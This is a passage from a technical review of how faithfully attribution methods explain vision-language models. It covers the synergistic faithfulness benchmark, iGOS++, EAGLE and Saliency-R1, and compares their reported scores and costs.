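| How the model works | Image and question | Question only | Image only | Neither |
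|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the image | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In visual question answering, a model is more likely to be able to answer from the question alone than from the image alone, because the image doesn't reveal what was asked. Xing and colleagues measured how often the question is enough by blurring the whole image. The probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer fell by less than 30% for 25.3% of the questions in MMVP, 8.9% in CV-Bench and 7.5% in MMStar. For Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, the figures were between 1.1% and 4.2%. The developers of these datasets chose questions that should require the image, so models could probably answer a larger share of ordinary questions without it. Xing and colleagues kept only the questions for which the image clearly mattered to all their models, which left 34% to 47%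 of each dataset.

Agarwal proposes three requirements for better explanations. First, if removing a modality changes the output a lot, the explanation for that modality must change too. Second, the output should stay the same when only the highlighted parts of a modality remain, and change when only those parts are removed. Third, small changes to one modality should change the explanations of both only slightly. The second requirement doesn't solve the redundancy problem, because its test leaves the other modality intact.

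### Rankings by image and by text

To show that redundancy matters in practice, Ky and colleagues ranked the eight methods and a random baseline by insertion minus deletion, once for images and once for text. They compared the two rankings by Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was −0.06 overall, 0.22 on RePOPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture) and 0.50 on MMStar. They conclude that single-modality tests give contradictory results.

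Nine methods form only 36 pairs, so a correlation of −0.06 means that the two rankings put 17 pairs in the same order and 19 in the opposite order. With so few methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. The two rankings can also both be right even if they disagree, because a method can rank patches well and words badly, as M2IB did on CLIP.

The scores behind the rankings are another reason to doubt them. On Qwen2.5-VL, every method's image score was between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets, too close to zero to rank the methods meaningfully. On RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5, random word rankings scored −0.633, although they should average about zero. A fixed random seed might explain this. RePOPE's questions are worded almost identically, so the same seed would put the same words first nearly every time.

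### The synergistic faithfulness formula

The new test removes image patches and words together as well as separately. For a share k between 0 and 1, let Iₖ be the top-ranked share k of the patches and Tₖ the top-ranked share k of the words, and let ∅ stand for a fully masked modality. Ky and colleagues define

deletion: d(k) = f(I∖Iₖ, T∖Tₖ) − f(I∖Iₖ, T) − f(I, T∖Tₖ) + f(I, T)

insertion: a(k) = f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, ∅) − f(∅, Tₖ) + f(∅, ∅)

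where I∖Iₖ is the image without its top-ranked patches. Each line is the same four-run difference that MultiSHAP and FIxLIP use for one patch and one word, but here it applies to a group of patches and a group of words. Synergistic faithfulness is the average of the areas under the two curves:

F = ½ × (∫ a(k) dk + ∫ d(k) dk), with k running from 0 to 1.

Each value of k needs six runs of the model. The outputs for the full input and the fully masked input are the same at every step, so they need only one run each, and K steps take 6K + 2 runs, or 62 for K = 10. Ky and colleagues replaced masked patches with a heavily blurred copy and masked words with padding tokens.

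They designed F as a cheap approximation to the Shapley interaction index. For units i and j among n units, this index is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

where S runs over all sets of other visible units, |S| is the number of units in S, and Δᵢⱼ(S) is the four-run difference. The weights give every size of S the same total influence, 1/(n − 1). An exact calculation for 2,000 units would take 2²⁰⁰⁰ runs.

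On 200 examples, F had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.92 with the index and took 11 seconds instead of 281 on one L40S graphics card. But Ky and colleagues calculated the index for eight units per input, not for single patches and words. The units were the top-ranked patches, the top-ranked words, and six random groups that each combined some of the remaining patches and words. Eight units have only 256 possible masks, so they could calculate the index exactly.

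F and the index correlate partly because they share terms. With eight units, the index takes a weighted average of the four-run difference over all 64 subsets of the other six. F uses only the difference with all the other units hidden and the one with all of them visible, which together carry 2/7 of the index's total weight. The correlation shows that F is a good shortcut for this coarse index, but not that either quantity identifies the right patches and words.

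### Joint use and redundant evidence

To illustrate F, suppose one image region and one word determine the output, and k increases in very small steps. The table gives F for an explanation that ranks both first, the average F for random rankings, and F for an explanation that ranks both last.

| How the model works | Ranked first | Random | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
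| Either is enough | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Uses only the word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model needs both pieces of evidence, F works as intended. If either is enough, removing both gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so an explanation that ranks both pieces first gets the lowest score, and one that ranks them last gets the highest. Ky and colleagues introduced F to deal with redundancy, but it favours the wrong explanation in their own example of perfect redundancy, where the older tests gave all explanations the same score. F therefore measures whether an explanation finds patches and words that the model uses jointly, and doesn't reward finding redundant evidence.

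When a question reveals its own answer, F is zero for every explanation. Such questions pull all the averages towards zero but don't distort the ranking of methods.

The worse of the two rankings also determines the score. If the model needs both a region and a word, F equals 1 minus the larger of p and q, where p is the fraction of patches that appear before the region and q is the fraction of words that appear before the needed word. A perfect image map with a useless word ranking therefore scores near zero.

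### Results on three models and three datasets

The benchmark includes AttnLRP, TAM and LLaVA-CAM, which the earlier comparisons on CLIP left out. AttnLRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among each layer's inputs, with special rules for attention. TAM (token activation map) uses the model's internal activations to make a map for one generated token at a time, and is designed to remove the part that comes from the preceding text. LLaVA-CAM adapts a smoothed form of Grad-CAM to the probabilities of generated tokens.

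Ky and colleagues tested all the methods on every question in RePOPE, CV-Bench and MMStar, which took about 300 hours of computation on graphics cards. The table gives the average F over the three models, with the standard deviation of the overall score in the last column.

| Method | CV-Bench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.10 |
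| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| Gradient × input | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.14 |
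| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.13 |

AttnLRP's lead over random rankings is 0.029, less than a quarter of the spread between questions. The lead is statistically clear over thousands of questions, with standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002 on the separate datasets, but it is weak evidence about any single explanation. If every question required exactly one region and one word, a random score of 0.073 would imply a perfect score of about 0.22. AttnLRP's lead would then be only a fifth of the gap between random and perfect scores.

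Much of the difference comes from one model, InternVL. On MMStar, AttnLRP scored 0.246 with InternVL, compared with 0.172 for random rankings. With Qwen2.5-VL, all eight methods scored between 0.065 and 0.079, and random rankings scored 0.068. The InternVL model is version 3.5 in the paper's main text but InternVL2-2B in its list of checkpoints.

Ky and colleagues conclude that TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both designed for generative vision-language models, favour visually striking objects over the interaction between image and question. For example, both methods highlight a bright red mat when the question is how many scarves are in the picture. The scores alone can't establish this, since F also depends on the word ranking. With LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE, TAM's word ranking scored −0.454 on the text-only test, so its low F may reflect poor word scores more than poor image maps.

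Integrated gradients was probably at a disadvantage too. Ky and colleagues used only five steps instead of the usual 20 or more, and they used a black image as the baseline although the test blurred patches instead of blackening them. They also ran AttnLRP without a rule that its developers recommend for image encoders, because the rule caused numerical errors.

### The cost of sampled interactions

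Ky and colleagues did not test LIME, although masking patches and words together would have let it score both. They excluded FIxLIP and MultiSHAP because of "intractable" exponential complexity. Exact calculations have that complexity, but both methods estimate interactions from samples, and the number of samples doesn't have to grow exponentially.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n units. It fitted decision trees to the masked outputs and extracted the interactions from the trees. This works because a few interactions account for most of the output, and because when an interaction among several units is important, interactions among some of those units usually are too. About 200 terms were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions. One of the four tests used CLIP with 60 to 85 patches and words, and two used language models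 that write answers. Across the tests, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than linear surrogates. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX, Kang and colleagues' earlier method, which takes about 20,000 runs for 100 units.

At 62 passes in 11 seconds, one pass in the benchmark took about 0.18 seconds. At that speed, the rule gives:

| Units | Masks | Time per explanation |
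|---|---|---|
| 64 image regions and 20 words | 1,074 to 4,296 | 3 to 13 minutes |
| 2,000 patches and tokens | 43,900 to 175,500 | 2 to 9 hours |

Interaction sampling is therefore practical for a single explanation if the units are large, but a benchmark would still take a long time. CV-Bench and MMStar together have 4,138 questions, so three minutes each would take more than 200 hours per model, though batching would reduce this. The rule also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and neither study measured its performance on a large set of written answers to questions about images, though Kang and colleagues give one such example.

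Computing time is a better reason to exclude FIxLIP. A generative model, like a fusion model, can't reuse encodings as CLIP does, so each of FIxLIP's two million scores would need its own run. At 0.18 seconds per run, that would take more than four days. LIME with 1,000 masks would take about three minutes, so the benchmark could have included it on a sample of questions.

### Masks optimised with gradients

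Ky and colleagues also left out two masking methods for generative models, because both score only the image. The first, from Xing and colleagues, adapts an older method called iGOS++. Instead of drawing random masks, it uses gradients to search for one good mask. M holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and Ĩ is a blurred copy of the image I. Apart from penalties that keep the blurred area small and smooth, the method minimises

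f(M ⊙ I + (1 − M) ⊙ Ĩ) − f((1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ Ĩ)

The first term is the score when the important pixels are blurred, and the second is the score when only those pixels are sharp. The search took an average of 7.4 seconds per example. Optimising separate masks for the two terms gave slightly better scores on most tests but took 19.1 seconds.

Xing and colleagues compared the result with gradient and attention methods on the questions that clearly required the image. They rescaled the scores so that the blurred image scores 0 and the original scores 1. IIA is related to integrated gradients. LLaVA-OneVision processes each image at several resolutions.

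| Method | LLaVA-1.5, insertion | LLaVA-1.5, deletion | LLaVA-OneVision, insertion | LLaVA-OneVision, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.441 | 0.679 | 0.501 | 0.341 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.418 | 0.778 | 0.589 | 0.528 |
| IIA | 0.805 | 0.401 | 0.551 | 0.576 |
| iGOS++ adaptation | 0.811 | 0.366 | 0.778 | 0.305 |

On MMVP, IIA came close to iGOS++'s optimised mask for LLaVA-1.5 but fell far behind it for LLaVA-OneVision. The comparison favours iGOS++ because that method optimises nearly the same quantities that the test measures.

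Xing and colleagues and the benchmark from Ky and colleagues both tested attention weighted by gradients on LLaVA-1.5, using questions from MMStar. Xing and colleagues found it worse than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion. In the benchmark, it scored higher than Grad-CAM on images, 0.106 against 0.010. The two studies used different questions from the dataset, different answer formats and different implementations, so it is uncertain which of these two well-known methods is better, even on the same model.

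### Greedy search with EAGLE

The second method is EAGLE, from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*. It needs only output probabilities and no gradients. EAGLE divides the image into superpixels, starts with none selected, and adds one at a time. At each step it tries every remaining superpixel and keeps the one with the highest value of

Σ p(answer tokens | selected superpixels only) + Σ [1 − p(answer tokens | all other superpixels)]

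The first sum is high if the selected superpixels are enough for the answer, and the second is high if the answer depends on them. Ranking V superpixels takes V²/2 + V/2 evaluations, each with two masked images. Chen and colleagues used 64 superpixels, which takes 2,080 evaluations. The search uses more masks than LIME's default of 1,000, but it is deterministic, so it has no sampling noise.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on single words in captions, such as the name of an object in an MS COCO photograph.

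| Model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.406 | 0.404 | 17.1 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | iGOS++ adaptation | 0.409 | 0.381 | 33.5 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | TAM | 0.386 | 0.416 | 1.7 | 16.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 283.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 24.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | iGOS++ adaptation | 0.482 | 0.348 | 53.1 | 82.1 |
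| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 435.6 | 18.0 |

EAGLE had by far the best scores, but took 89 to 167 times as long as TAM. Because EAGLE needs no backward pass, it used less than half as much memory as LLaVA-CAM and less than a quarter as much as the iGOS++ adaptation. Only EAGLE and TAM would have run on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

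The faithfulness scores are not fully independent of EAGLE, because its search optimises them directly. The search maximises the total of its objective over all steps, which equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, apart from a constant. EAGLE's results therefore mainly show how high the score can go. Chen and colleagues call EAGLE a potential upper bound for attribution.

A pointing test gives more independent evidence because EAGLE does not optimise for it, although the test measures location rather than faithfulness. For LLaVA-1.5, the highest point of EAGLE's map was inside the box around the named object in 81% of cases, compared with 66% for the iGOS++ adaptation, 25% for LLaVA-CAM and 18% for TAM.

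EAGLE's corrections of wrong answers are even better evidence. InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon that was partly behind a fork. EAGLE identified the head of the fork as the cause, and when the researchers removed that region, the model recognised the spoon. This result doesn't depend on whether the heat map looks sensible, because the researchers changed the input and checked the written answer. In another example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the error to a surfboard.

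EAGLE's advantage was smaller for whole answers. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, its insertion score exceeded its deletion score by 0.049, compared with 0.142 for captions. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller margins to the model relying more on reasoning and language when it answers questions. They also measure this reliance for each token by adding superpixels in EAGLE's order and recording how far the token's probability rises above its minimum. A probability that stays flat indicates that the text determined the token.

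The same comparison gives a very different result for the iGOS++ adaptation. In the study by Xing and colleagues, its insertion score on MMVP with LLaVA-1.5 exceeded its deletion score by 0.445. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the gap was 0.002 for the whole answer and 0.004 for the tokens that depended most on the image. Rescaling explains only part of the difference between the studies. Those tokens changed by more than 0.2 when the whole image was hidden, so rescaling would raise 0.004 to about 0.02 at most. The choice of questions may explain the rest, as may the fill value, since the adaptation optimises its mask for a blurred background. In both studies, developers tested their own method against a rival's and found that their own performed better.

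### Direct contributions in Saliency-R1

All these methods are too slow to use while training a model. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a map that needs no extra forward or backward passes. In every layer, attention adds a weighted vector from each visual token to the vector that predicts the next word. Gong and colleagues multiply each of these additions by the output weights for the predicted word, sum over the layers, and discard negative totals. This gives each visual token's direct contribution to the word's score. The map ignores indirect effects, such as information that first passes from a visual token to a word of the question.

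The test used 1,000 COCO images and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The scores are average log-likelihoods of the model's output, rescaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the original scores 100. The columns give the score after removing or restoring 5%, 15% or 30% of the pixels.

| Method | Deletion 5% | 15% | 30% | Insertion 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 82.4 | 78.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
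| Rollout | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 | −0.1 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| Saliency-R1 map | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 45.2 |

The new map did best on deletion, and was about as good as AttnLRP and TAM on insertion at 30%. AttnLRP clearly beat Grad-CAM, as it did in the benchmark from Ky and colleagues, although this test masked only the image. Captions avoid the problem of questions that give the answer away, but some redundancy remains because the earlier words of a caption make the later ones easier to predict, as with the painter's name. Gong and colleagues did not include a masking method, so we can't tell from their results whether LIME or EAGLE would have done better on the same images.

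They then used the map in training, giving the model a higher reward when more of the map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19% to 30%, compared with 25% after similar training without this reward. Accuracy on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, rose from 84.0% to 88.2%, though ordinary fine-tuning alone had already raised it to 87.2%. The larger share inside the box is weak evidence that the model relies more on the right regions, because the training rewarded the map directly. The model could learn to increase the direct contributions from the box while still relying on indirect contributions from elsewhere. One could test this without the map by hiding the area inside the box and comparing how much the answers change before and after training.
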